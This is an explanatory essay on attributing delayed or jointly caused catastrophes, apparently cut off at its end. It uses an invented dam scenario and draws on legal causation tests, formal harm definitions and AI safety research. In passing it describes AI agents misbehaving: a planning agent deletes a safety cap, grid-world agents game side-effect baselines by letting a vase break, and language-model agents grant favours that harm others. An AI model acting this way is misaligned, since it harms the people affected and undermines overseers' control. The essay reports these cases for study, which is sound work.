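# Attributing a Catastrophe to the Responsible Action When Harms Are Delayed or Jointly Caused

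## What has to be attributed, and why it is hard

Attribution means finding that a particular action, or set of actions, was responsible for a particular harm. Courts do this to decide who must pay or go to prison, accident investigators to learn what went wrong, and engineers to train a machine on its own failures. It is easy when one action leads directly to one harm, but hard when the harm comes long after the action, when several actions would each have been enough to cause it, or when many small contributions add up. Catastrophes are also rare, so there is seldom a second one to check the answer against.

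An invented example has all of these difficulties. A village lies below a dam and floods whenever the dam releases more than 500 cubic metres of water a second. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own, run the dam under a human supervisor. On day 0 a planning agent deletes the rule that caps the total release at 500. On day 5 the supervisor mutes the downstream alarm. Nothing else happens until day 20, when the gate agents, which each control one gate, open their gates and the village floods.

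Each gate's contribution depends on how many gates there were and how much water each let through. All figures are in cubic metres per second.

| Gates opened on day 20 | Total release | If one gate had stayed shut |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 600 | 1,200 | 600: flood |
| Two of 600, one flow arriving an hour earlier | 1,200 | 600: flood, an hour later if the missing flow is the early one |
| Two of 300 | 600 | 300: no flood |
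| Ten of 60 | 600 | 540: flood |
| One of 400 and two of 200 | 800 | 400 without the large gate: no flood; 600 without a small one: flood |

If two gates release 600 each, the flood is overdetermined, because either gate is sufficient and closing only one would not have prevented the flood. If one flow arrives an hour before the other, this becomes a case of preemption, because the first flow causes the flood before the second can. Two gates that release 300 each flood the village only together. With ten gates of 60, closing any one would not prevent the flood, but closing any two would, since the remaining eight release only 480. In the last variant, the flood needs the large gate and at least one of the two small gates, but neither small gate in particular.

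A working cap would have prevented the flood in all five variants. But muting the alarm released no water, so whether the supervisor's act counts at all depends on whether the harm is the flood itself or its effect on people who had no warning.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

A cause is an action that helped bring about the harm. Under the but-for test, the usual first check, an action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test counts two gates of 300 as causes but counts neither of two gates of 600 as one, which is absurd. The legal philosopher Michael Moore notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that Anglo-American courts hold both actors liable in cases like the second. Whichever test is right, it classifies each action only as a cause or not a cause.

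Responsibility comes in degrees. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, compares two elections. When a candidate wins 11–0, every supporter is a cause of the victory, yet each seems to matter less than in a 6–5 win, where one changed vote would have reversed the result. The paper defines an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of other things that would have had to be different for the action to be decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Each gate of 600 gets 1/2, because the other gate would have had to stay shut, and each gate of 300 gets 1, because it was already decisive.

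Blame is responsibility adjusted for what the agent knew, intended and could have done. Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge. In one of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient dies. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if the doctor didn't know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A court may care more about what the doctor should have known. In another example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of the ten knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intention and alternative actions, though they say that moral questions seem to need both.

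Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, take the missing conditions from moral philosophy. They adopt an account on which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it acts autonomously and intentionally, can tell right from wrong, caused the outcome by its action, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. In their example, a self-driving car has broken brakes and barriers on both sides of the road, so its control software cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian. They think it would be unjustified to hold the software responsible. Much of what they include in "responsible" is what Chockler and Halpern would call blame.

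In the dam example, these judgements can easily apply to different actors. A gate agent that released its 60 on schedule, with no view of the other nine gates, contributed to the flood but is hardly to blame for it. The supervisor released no water but may still be the one who should have known better.

### What the attribution is for

Antony Honoré, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on causation in the law, called the notion of cause a "multi-purpose tool". People use it to predict, to explain, and to decide what an agent is responsible for. Someone assigning responsibility may want to compensate the victims, blame a wrongdoer or prevent a repeat, and the right answer can depend on the purpose.

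Preemption shows this most clearly. Suppose the villagers want compensation for their houses. The first flow ruined the houses, and the second reached a village that was already under water. According to Moore, courts hold only the actor behind the first flow liable in such cases. But the two gate agents may have opened their gates at the same moment and on the same information, differing only in how far the water had to travel. It is hard to see why one would be more to blame than the other. And an engineer who wants to prevent another flood has to correct both gates, because correcting the first alone would only delay the flood by an hour.

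Moore argues that the meaning of "cause" in law depends on the law's purpose. Economists of law tend to think that liability exists to give people incentives to avoid harm, and they have often proposed counting anything that raised the probability of the harm as a cause. Deleting the cap would easily qualify under that definition. Others hold that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, exists to make wrongdoers repair the injuries they caused, and that criminal law exists to punish people for harm they culpably caused. On that view, a court can't substitute a raised probability for the real causal relation and has to find out what that relation is. Moore treats the dispute over the law's purposes as open.

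The party that owes compensation may also not be the one that caused the harm because, as Honoré explains, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer pays for the wrongs of an employee, and the keeper of a dangerous dog pays for its bite. A burglar who gets hurt breaking a window may collect nothing, whatever caused the injury. Honoré adds that modern law attaches responsibility only to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states. If so, the planning agent and the gate agents could all be causes of the flood, yet none of them could owe the villagers anything. The villagers would claim against the company that runs the dam, even though it opened no gate.

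Aviation rules separate prevention from blame. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention. According to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the investigation. A British statutory order contains the same restriction in an article headed *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. An investigator with that brief could recommend restoring the cap at the dam without deciding whether anyone had been wrong to delete it. In the ten-gate variant, that would be much better than recommending any instruction to a single gate agent, since the other nine gates would flood the village regardless.

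### Credit assignment

Machine learning has a version of this problem called credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward or penalty, so that a system can adjust its behaviour. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski defines it more broadly as the problem of turning feedback into better strategy, and sees it in elections and courts as well as in computers. In Demski's example of the difficulty, a learner takes the critical action at time 12 but does not see the payoff until time 32, and nothing in the payoff shows that the action at time 12 was responsible.

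A common but crude remedy is to credit or penalise every action that came before the outcome. Most of those adjustments are wrong in any one case, but over many repetitions the errors cancel out and the useful actions end up with more credit than the rest. Demski points out that this assumes either that experience comes in separate episodes whose rewards are independent of one another, or that the learner gets into the same situation repeatedly. If neither is true, the learner needs a model of how its actions lead to results, much as a company that loses money works out whether the problem is in sales or production before it fires anyone. The flooding of a village is a single episode with no repetitions, so the learner has to rely on such a model.

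Language-model agents have made the problem larger. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it and describes agents that take from ten to more than a hundred turns per task and routinely read and write more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). If the only signal is success or failure at the end, and the training method spreads it evenly across all actions, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

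Newer methods are designed to be more selective. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one that mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the single step, and sets the mixture for each step by how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. On two benchmarks, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and WebShop (simulated online shopping), it had the highest average success rates among the methods compared. Its limits for attribution are fairly clear, because the score measures the model's uncertainty, and a planning agent could delete the cap without being uncertain. Zhang warns more generally against using "credit" for both a step's predictive value and its causal contribution, which are different quantities.

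### Learning with catastrophes

The problem is severe in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because some failures must not happen even once. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano 2019), a post first published in May 2016, gives a general model of the problem. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle can determine whether any transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle might be a human quality analyst. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants its oracle to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

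The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the world. In principle, one could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no more turn up. Christiano notes that this search is hopelessly large and suggests replacing it with an adversary that learns to set up situations in which the agent fails. Once the agent acts for real, it can no longer consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. Under the model's assumptions, success is possible because some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

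The method then depends on what the oracle labels catastrophic. For the label to apply, Christiano requires that the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and that its observations are plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the assumption that safe policies exist. If the environment can do anything a computer could compute, and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter what the agent does. No policy is then safe in every environment, so the problem has no solution. Making it solvable requires either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's actions too. Shah suspected that judging actions would mean asking whether they were "knowably going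 to cause something bad to happen", which is a narrower goal than preventing every catastrophe.

A commenter with the username rmoehn replied that the post already covers this, because the oracle sees actions as well as observations and the first condition concerns a decision. That reading of the text is correct, but Shah answered that the open question was how such an oracle would work in practice. rmoehn then restated the difficulty, which is that the oracle has to decide whether the agent can be held accountable for the catastrophe, and the post does not say how. Shah agreed, and they settled on the view that the post did not have to supply a method, but should either flag accountability as something the oracle needs or argue that the oracle does not need it.

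The dam contains an example of Shah's hostile environment if we treat one of the ten gate agents as the learner and the rest of the dam as its environment. The other nine gates release 540 and flood the village whatever this agent does. An oracle that looks only at the flood will mark the transcript catastrophic whether the agent opens its gate or keeps it shut, so training on those labels cannot teach the agent anything. An oracle that also looks at decisions can distinguish the two actions, but it has to judge whether opening one gate that releases 60 was a catastrophically bad decision. If it reasons that the gate made no difference, it must pass all ten transcripts, and the village floods with nobody at fault. If it fails all ten, it needs to explain why an action that changed nothing should count.

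Delay causes a separate problem with the planning agent. Its transcript for day 0 shows that it deleted a rule, but the flood hasn't happened yet. If the episode ends there, the oracle has to recognise the deletion as catastrophic twenty days before the flood. If the episode runs to day 20, the oracle has to pick out the deletion from everything else the agent did in between. A mistake in either case enters the training data and then affects the agent's learned constraints, which are limits on behaviour that it acquires from examples rather than explicit rules.

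Other work on avoiding catastrophes has mostly set aside the problem of tracing them to the responsible action. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched agents learn Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper distinguishes catastrophes that an agent can still avoid at the last moment from those in which the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier, as often happens when a player loses a point in Pong. Its experiments used only the first kind, so the overseer never had to trace a catastrophe back to an earlier error.

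*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds attribution into its model by giving each time step its own probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through the whole run. If the model is applied literally to the dam, day 0 gets a probability of 1, because the gates stayed shut that day, and the entire loss falls on day 20. The agent can ask a mentor for the right action a limited number of times, but it never sees these probabilities. Both this paper and a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explain that in the real world one observes whether a catastrophe occurred, but never how probable it was. An observer at the dam on day 19 would have had no catastrophe to report, even though the cap had been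 deleted and the alarm muted.

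## Stating the harm and what it is compared with

An attribution starts by describing the outcome, and the wording affects which actions count as causes. In the dam variant where two gates release 600 each and the flows arrive an hour apart, the first flow might reach the village at 3 p.m. If the harm is "the village flooded", neither flow passes the but-for test, because the other would have flooded the village anyway. If the harm is "the village flooded at 3 p.m.", the first flow passes, because without it the flood would have come at 4 p.m., but the second still fails.

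### How finely to describe the event

David Lewis, in *Causation As Influence* (2000), calls an event fragile if a slight change in its timing or manner would have made it a different event. It is sometimes plainly right to treat an event as fragile. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually if nobody had hanged him, but that would have been a different death, so the hanging caused his actual death.

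Small differences are harder to assess. In another of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Calling Suzy's throw a cause on the ground that this very shattering would not have happened without it requires treating the later shattering as a different event. But people normally say that the same event could have happened slightly later. Lewis thinks there is no determinate answer to how much delay turns one event into another.

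One way to avoid this problem is to keep the same definition of the event and ask about its timing. Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, proposed that an action is a cause if, without it, the event would not have happened or would have happened later. Suzy's throw hastened the shattering and Billy's did not, so only hers is a cause. The rule also works for the two flows. But it doesn't count actions that delay an event as causes. Suppose an operator holds a gate shut for twelve hours, delaying a flood from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. Under Paul's rule, the operator did not cause the flood. Lewis, like Paul, preferred a rule that treats hastening and delaying alike, and he extended it to any difference in time or manner. That makes the operator a cause of the flood, even if the delay saved lives. Lewis suspects that people resist this conclusion because an action that delays an event often causes the later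 version by preventing an earlier one, and they overlook that it can do both.

The wider rule counts far too many things as causes. If poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner counts as a cause of the death. Lewis replies that people may ignore negligible differences, and that Suzy's throw makes a much bigger difference to the shattering than Billy's does. Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and that Lewis's account lacks a requirement of physical connection. Such a requirement would seem to rule out the muted alarm as a cause, because it sent nothing down the valley.

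If investigators can choose how much detail to include when describing a harm, they can base that choice on what the victims lost. An extra hour would not save a house, but it would give someone who needs forty minutes enough time to get out. "The houses were ruined" and "eight people drowned without warning" are then separate harms, and the muted alarm is relevant only to the second.

### Choosing the baseline

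When we say that an action left people worse off, we are comparing what happened with some other course of events, the baseline. Suppose eight villagers drowned and a working alarm would have saved them. In one version, the supervisor mutes the alarm on day 5. In another, the alarm breaks down on day 5, and the supervisor notices but leaves it off.

| Baseline | Supervisor mutes the alarm | Alarm breaks down and supervisor leaves it |
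|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Alarm would have sounded: harm | Alarm would have stayed off: no harm |
| What a careful supervisor would have done | Alarm would have sounded: harm | Alarm would have been working again: harm |
| A standing procedure that keeps the alarm off until day 30 | Alarm would have stayed off: no harm | Alarm would have stayed off: no harm |

If conduct is compared with doing nothing, no omission can be blamed for a harm. Comparing it with what a careful supervisor would have done is better for someone with a duty to act, but this requires a judgement about proper conduct to settle what seemed to be a question of fact. A default policy is easy to apply because it is already written down, but if the policy is bad, nobody who follows it can be blamed for the harm that results.

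An AI agent can also be compared with one that always hands the decision to a human, a baseline that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy. If an AI agent had muted the alarm, and the supervisor would have muted it too, this baseline would show no harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a statistical paper, treats the choice of baseline as normative and recommends making it with domain experts and the people affected.

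### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the baseline part of the definition. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a specified default action, given everything that actually happened. If the person cares only about the outcome, the formula is

harm = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The sum runs over each outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, P is the probability that it would have done so, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum sets any case in which the default would have been worse to zero, so it cannot cancel a loss elsewhere.

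Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, since every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived. The formula can also be applied after a death. A death following treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5, the probability that the patient would have survived untreated, and a death following treatment 1 has a harm of 0.

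Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default level
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

"Caused" has a formal meaning here that goes beyond the but-for test, because one may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were while changing the action. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse. In one example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. Whether the harm was strict depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob, but not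 strictly. If it could also have alerted Bob, and Bob would have steered clear, the harm was strict.

The two groups disagree about a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. They object that, under the definition Richens and colleagues propose, there is no harm if the guideline treatment is the default action, because the doctor did what the default required. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the treatment was harmful is comparing it with no treatment. Their formula gives the expected result with that default, so the dispute is about who picks the default.

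The two definitions are harder to reconcile in another of their cases. A soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer did not. The soldier dies either way, so Richens and colleagues find that the officer did no harm. The other definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by that definition the officer's decision harmed the soldier. The extra condition for strict harm does not change this result, because it excludes only alternatives that would have been worse, and attempting a rescue would have been exactly as bad. Richens and colleagues seem right about the officer, because he could not have saved the soldier.

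But their basic formula handles preemption badly. If the first flow had not come, the second would have ruined the same houses an hour later, so by that formula the first flow did them no harm. They therefore allow the investigator to ignore certain causal paths, here the one by which the first flow left the second nothing to destroy. Beckers and colleagues complain that the definition doesn't determine which paths to ignore. Richens and colleagues choose differently in two cases with the same causal structure. They find harm when a thief steals $1 and thereby stops a second thief from stealing $2, but none when someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They regard these as different questions about harm, so the investigator has to decide which one to ask.

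A later criticism concerns choices among three or more options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a hypothetical tuberculosis trial in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option more likely to help than harm could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which are the same for all three options under their scoring.

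This is a good argument against counting how many people end up worse off. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who weigh each loss by its size. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average outcome, and a ranking by averages can't be circular. But averages alone are of little use for attribution, because treatments 1 and 2 have the same average outcome even though only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived.

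### Penalising a learner only for the harm it caused

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use counterfactual harm in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and penalties. A common method raises the penalty for breaking a safety limit until the violations stop. If a vehicle is already sliding into a wall, no action can prevent the violation, so the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Their remedy is to penalise only what the learner added to the violation, compared with a safe default policy such as braking hard. Leaving out the discount on later violations, the formula is

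harm = E[max(0, L − max(0, D))]

L is the worst violation that follows under the learner's policy. D is the worst violation expected if the default policy had taken over at that moment, under the same or similar random conditions. Positive values of L and D are violations, and negative values are safety margins. E is the average over what might happen. Training aims for zero harm. Suppose the default policy is to brake, and braking would have led to a crash of severity 5. A learner that crashes at severity 5 has then caused a harm of 0, and one that crashes at severity 7 has caused a harm of 2. If braking would have avoided the crash, the harm of the severity 7 crash is 7. The inner maximum ensures that a learner that stays safe has caused no harm, even if braking would have left a wider margin.

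The result depends on how one states the violation. In the variant with ten gates of 60, the release was 100 over the limit and would have been 40 over if one gate had stayed shut. Each gate agent therefore caused a harm of 60 if the violation is the excess water, but 0 if the violation is the flooding of the village, which would have happened anyway.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a rover drove round a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and its default policy was to brake hard while steering towards the centre. In the other, a tractor parked a trailer, and its default policy was to brake hard and keep the wheels where they were. The researchers trained one version to reduce the size of the harm and another to reduce its probability. The table compares these with Direct Behavior Specification, an earlier method with no default policy. "Success" is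 the share of runs that safely reached the goal from starting points where the default policy would have stayed safe.

| Method | Rover: success | Rover: runs with harm | Tractor: success | Tractor: runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce size of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Reduce probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Direct Behavior Specification | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |

In each simulation, one of the two harm-based versions had the fewest harmful runs of the ten methods, but it was a different version each time. Vaskov and colleagues explain that zero harm with the tractor required braking at exactly the maximum, which the learner rarely tried. The experiments had advantages that an investigator at the dam would lack. There was only one agent, the researchers designed the default policy by hand, and the simulator could replay the same random conditions.

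Li, Wu and Shi work from recorded data instead in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They reduce the reward at each step in proportion to the probability that the chosen action gave a worse result than a reference action. The data never show both results for the same person, so the method has to assume how strongly the two are correlated, and they recommend trying a range of values. The method also compares only the immediate results of each step. Deleting the cap had no immediate result, so the planning agent would get no penalty on day 0.

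### Simulating what follows if the agent stops now

Research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task, has dealt with delay more directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds:

- **Starting state.** The penalty covers every change since the start, whoever made it. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
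- **Inaction.** The comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted. Some agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put it back to break, because it would have broken without them.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The comparison is with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. This baseline produced neither behaviour.

Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The method therefore runs two simulations, one starting after the action and the other from the state in which the agent skipped it. The agent does nothing from then on in either simulation, and the penalty depends on the difference between them. At the dam, the simulation that starts after the deletion would end in a flood on day 20, and the other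 would not, so the penalty would correctly fall on the planning agent on day 0. But the simulation would have to predict twenty days of the gate agents' behaviour, whereas the grid-world experiments used a perfect model of the environment.

Even with perfect prediction, the method can fail once the agent has acted. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door behind it. A planning agent that had deleted the cap would likewise gain nothing by restoring it on day 1. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode instead. That would reward closing the door,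 but the same kind of baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt.

The method also fails when doing nothing is disastrous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car leaves things no worse than the baseline, in which the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a default such as following the road, but note that this is hard to define for tasks in general. Vaskov and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a safe default, but somebody has to supply one for each task.

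Stepwise inaction remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly and never penalises inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices agents' actions much as an insurer would, also compares each action with a null action. The paper counts only changes to designated external systems that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse by itself. Muting an alarm could easily fall outside that definition, since the agent that muted it can switch it back on.

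Side-effect penalties can also make agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried automatic feedback on downstream errors, including a version that identified the exact code responsible. Their results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

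## Testing for causes when several actions were each enough

After choosing a harm and a baseline, an investigator still has to work out which actions caused the harm. Under the but-for test, deleting the cap is a cause in every variant, but when each gate agent released 600, neither release counts as a cause, because removing just one still leaves enough water for a flood. Wright (2001) concludes in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that an action that passes the test is a cause, but an action that fails it may also be one.

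This happens more often than the example suggests, because courts ask whether the wrongful part of someone's conduct contributed to the harm, such as a driver's excess speed rather than the decision to drive. Consider the two gates that each released 300. Both releases pass the but-for test if the alternative is a shut gate. But suppose each agent had permission to release 250, so that only the extra 50 was wrongful. Without gate A's extra 50, the total would have been 550 and the village would still have flooded. The same is true of gate B. Either excess was enough to cause the flood when added to the permitted releases, so the but-for test clears both agents.

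Removing both gates together is a poor repair to the test, because the same method would make almost anything a cause. German criminal lawyers have a formula for it, which Wright and Puppe (2016) reject in *Causation*. The formula counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them would not prevent the harm but removing all of them would. Suppose the group contains the two gates of 600 and a cyclist who happened to be crossing the dam. Removing the cyclist alone changes nothing and removing the whole group prevents the flood, so the formula counts the cyclist as a cause.

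Another fix is to describe the harm as a flood from a release of 1,200, which needed both gates. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the conclusion, because an investigator who includes both gates in the description has already decided that both matter.

### Two fires that merged

Justice Owen (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, gave the Wisconsin Supreme Court's answer in a case about two fires. Sparks from the railway's locomotive started one northeast of the plaintiff's property, and another, of unknown origin, came from the northwest. The fires merged 940 feet north of the property and destroyed it, as either would have done alone.

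The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. Nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. The owner did not have to prove who had started the northwest fire, and the railway had to prove a natural origin if it wanted to rely on one. The fire was small and only a day old, nothing in the record pointed to a natural origin, and the court was satisfied that a person had set it.

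Owen left open that a wrongdoer might escape liability if the other fire had a natural cause such as lightning, or if it was so much larger that it engulfed the wrongdoer's fire. The lightning exception is odd as a statement about causes. Suppose gate B had stayed shut and a cloudburst had sent 600 down a side stream. Gate A's water would have done exactly what it did before, yet whoever was responsible for the gate could now escape liability. The exception makes more sense as a rule about who should pay, since the villagers would have lost their houses even if nobody had done anything wrong.

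Lawyers disagree about how far courts follow it. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, reports that the weight of modern authority holds the wrongdoer liable even if the other cause was innocent. Wright reports that courts generally let off defendants who can prove the harm would have happened anyway without any wrongdoing.

*Kingston* therefore settles who pays but contains no test for causes. The court accepted the jury's finding that both fires were causes, then refused the railway its usual defence for reasons of fairness.

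### From "substantial factor" to the Third Restatement

Many American courts have dealt with such cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Jeremiah Smith, who proposed the phrase in 1912, meant it as a guide to how far responsibility should extend. He accepted the but-for test for finding causes, with an exception for simultaneous causes that were each enough to produce the harm. The American Law Institute adopted the phrase in 1934 and again in 1965 in its Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law that many courts rely on.

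The 1965 version lists what to consider in deciding whether conduct was substantial:

- how many other factors contributed, and how much
- whether the conduct set a continuous force in motion or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it
- how much time had passed

The factors on this list would favor the planning agent, because its deletion of the cap was harmless until the gates opened twenty days later. The deletion was plainly a cause regardless of the delay or the later opening of the gates.

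The phrase "substantial factor" also gives a jury no guidance. Fischer notes that a jury could find that a match thrown into a forest fire was not a substantial factor, even if the match alone would have been enough to cause the damage. Nobody could then tell whether the jury thought the match had no effect or one too small to matter. Dan Dobbs, another torts scholar, called the test an incantation, and Wright hopes it will be abandoned and remembered that way.

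The Third Restatement (2010) separated the question of whether the conduct brought about the harm, which it calls "factual cause", from the question of how far responsibility should extend, which it calls "scope of liability". Wright and Puppe, citing its commentary, explain that a word like "substantial" adds a judgement of significance to what should be a question of fact.

The Third Restatement uses but-for as its basic test of factual cause, with a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes. Under that rule, if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. This gives the right answer for two gates that each release 600 and open together. For ten gates that each release 60, it is unclear whether "in the absence of the others" means all nine or just one. If all nine others had stayed shut,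 gate A would have flooded nobody, but if only one had, gate A would have been a but-for cause of the flood.

The rule also covers only acts. Wright had already criticised a similar limit in the earlier Restatements with the example of a chain that can hold 200 pounds. Bob lets it rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol, who doesn't know about the rust, loads it with 220. The chain would have broken without the rust, or with the rust if Carol had loaded only 200 pounds. Each fault was enough to break the chain, but Bob's was a failure to act. Wright and Puppe think the drafters were trying to state the more general test that their commentary relies on.

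### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

That test is NESS, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It starts from the observation that hardly anything is sufficient for a harm by itself. A spark needs dry fuel and oxygen to burn down a house. In 1959 Honoré and the legal philosopher Herbert Hart proposed that a condition is causally relevant if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. They built on John Stuart Mill, who had pointed out that different sets of conditions can produce the same effect.

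Wright named the test in 1985 and extended it. In his 2001 version, a condition contributed to a harm if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. This necessity requirement excludes irrelevant facts. Otherwise, one could add the pink ribbon in a fire-starter's hair to a set that was already sufficient and call the ribbon a cause.

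With two gates of 600, one minimal sufficient set contains gate A, the missing cap and the village's position below the dam. Another contains gate B instead of gate A, so both gates are causes.

With ten gates releasing 60 each, any nine are enough to flood the village and any eight are not, so every group of nine, together with the background conditions, is a minimal sufficient set. Each gate belongs to nine of the ten such groups, so every gate is a cause, although none was necessary and none was close to sufficient alone. A gate left out of a set is still treated as open, so one has to check that it did not stop the other nine from having their effect. Here it did not, because its extra 60 only added to the flow.

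Hart and Honoré apparently assumed that a cause had to be either necessary for the harm or sufficient for it on its own, which would have excluded all ten gates. Wright dropped that assumption and used a 1904 New York case, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, to show why. Twenty-six mill owners had each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. The court held that all of them had caused the injury, even though none had caused it alone. How to divide the loss among them is a separate question.

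Unequal contributions are more controversial. Suppose gate A releases 600 and gate B releases 300 at the same time. Gate A is sufficient alone, so it is hard to find a set that needs gate B. Wright finds one by describing gate A as having released "at least 201", which is true. That amount is not enough by itself, so the set needs gate B's 300. Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer who independently developed much the same test, won't use such a description to make gate B a cause when gate A was enough by itself. Wright and Puppe describe the disagreement but don't resolve it.

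Wright argues that it cannot matter who supplied which part of the water. If gate A's 600 cubic metres a second had instead come from ten gates releasing 60 each, gate B would form a minimal set with any four of them, and Puppe would also count it as a cause. Wright's argument seems right as physics, but it also means that a gate leaking a single cubic metre a second counts as a cause, so the investigator gets a long list of causes and needs another rule to remove the trivial ones.

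### The desert traveller

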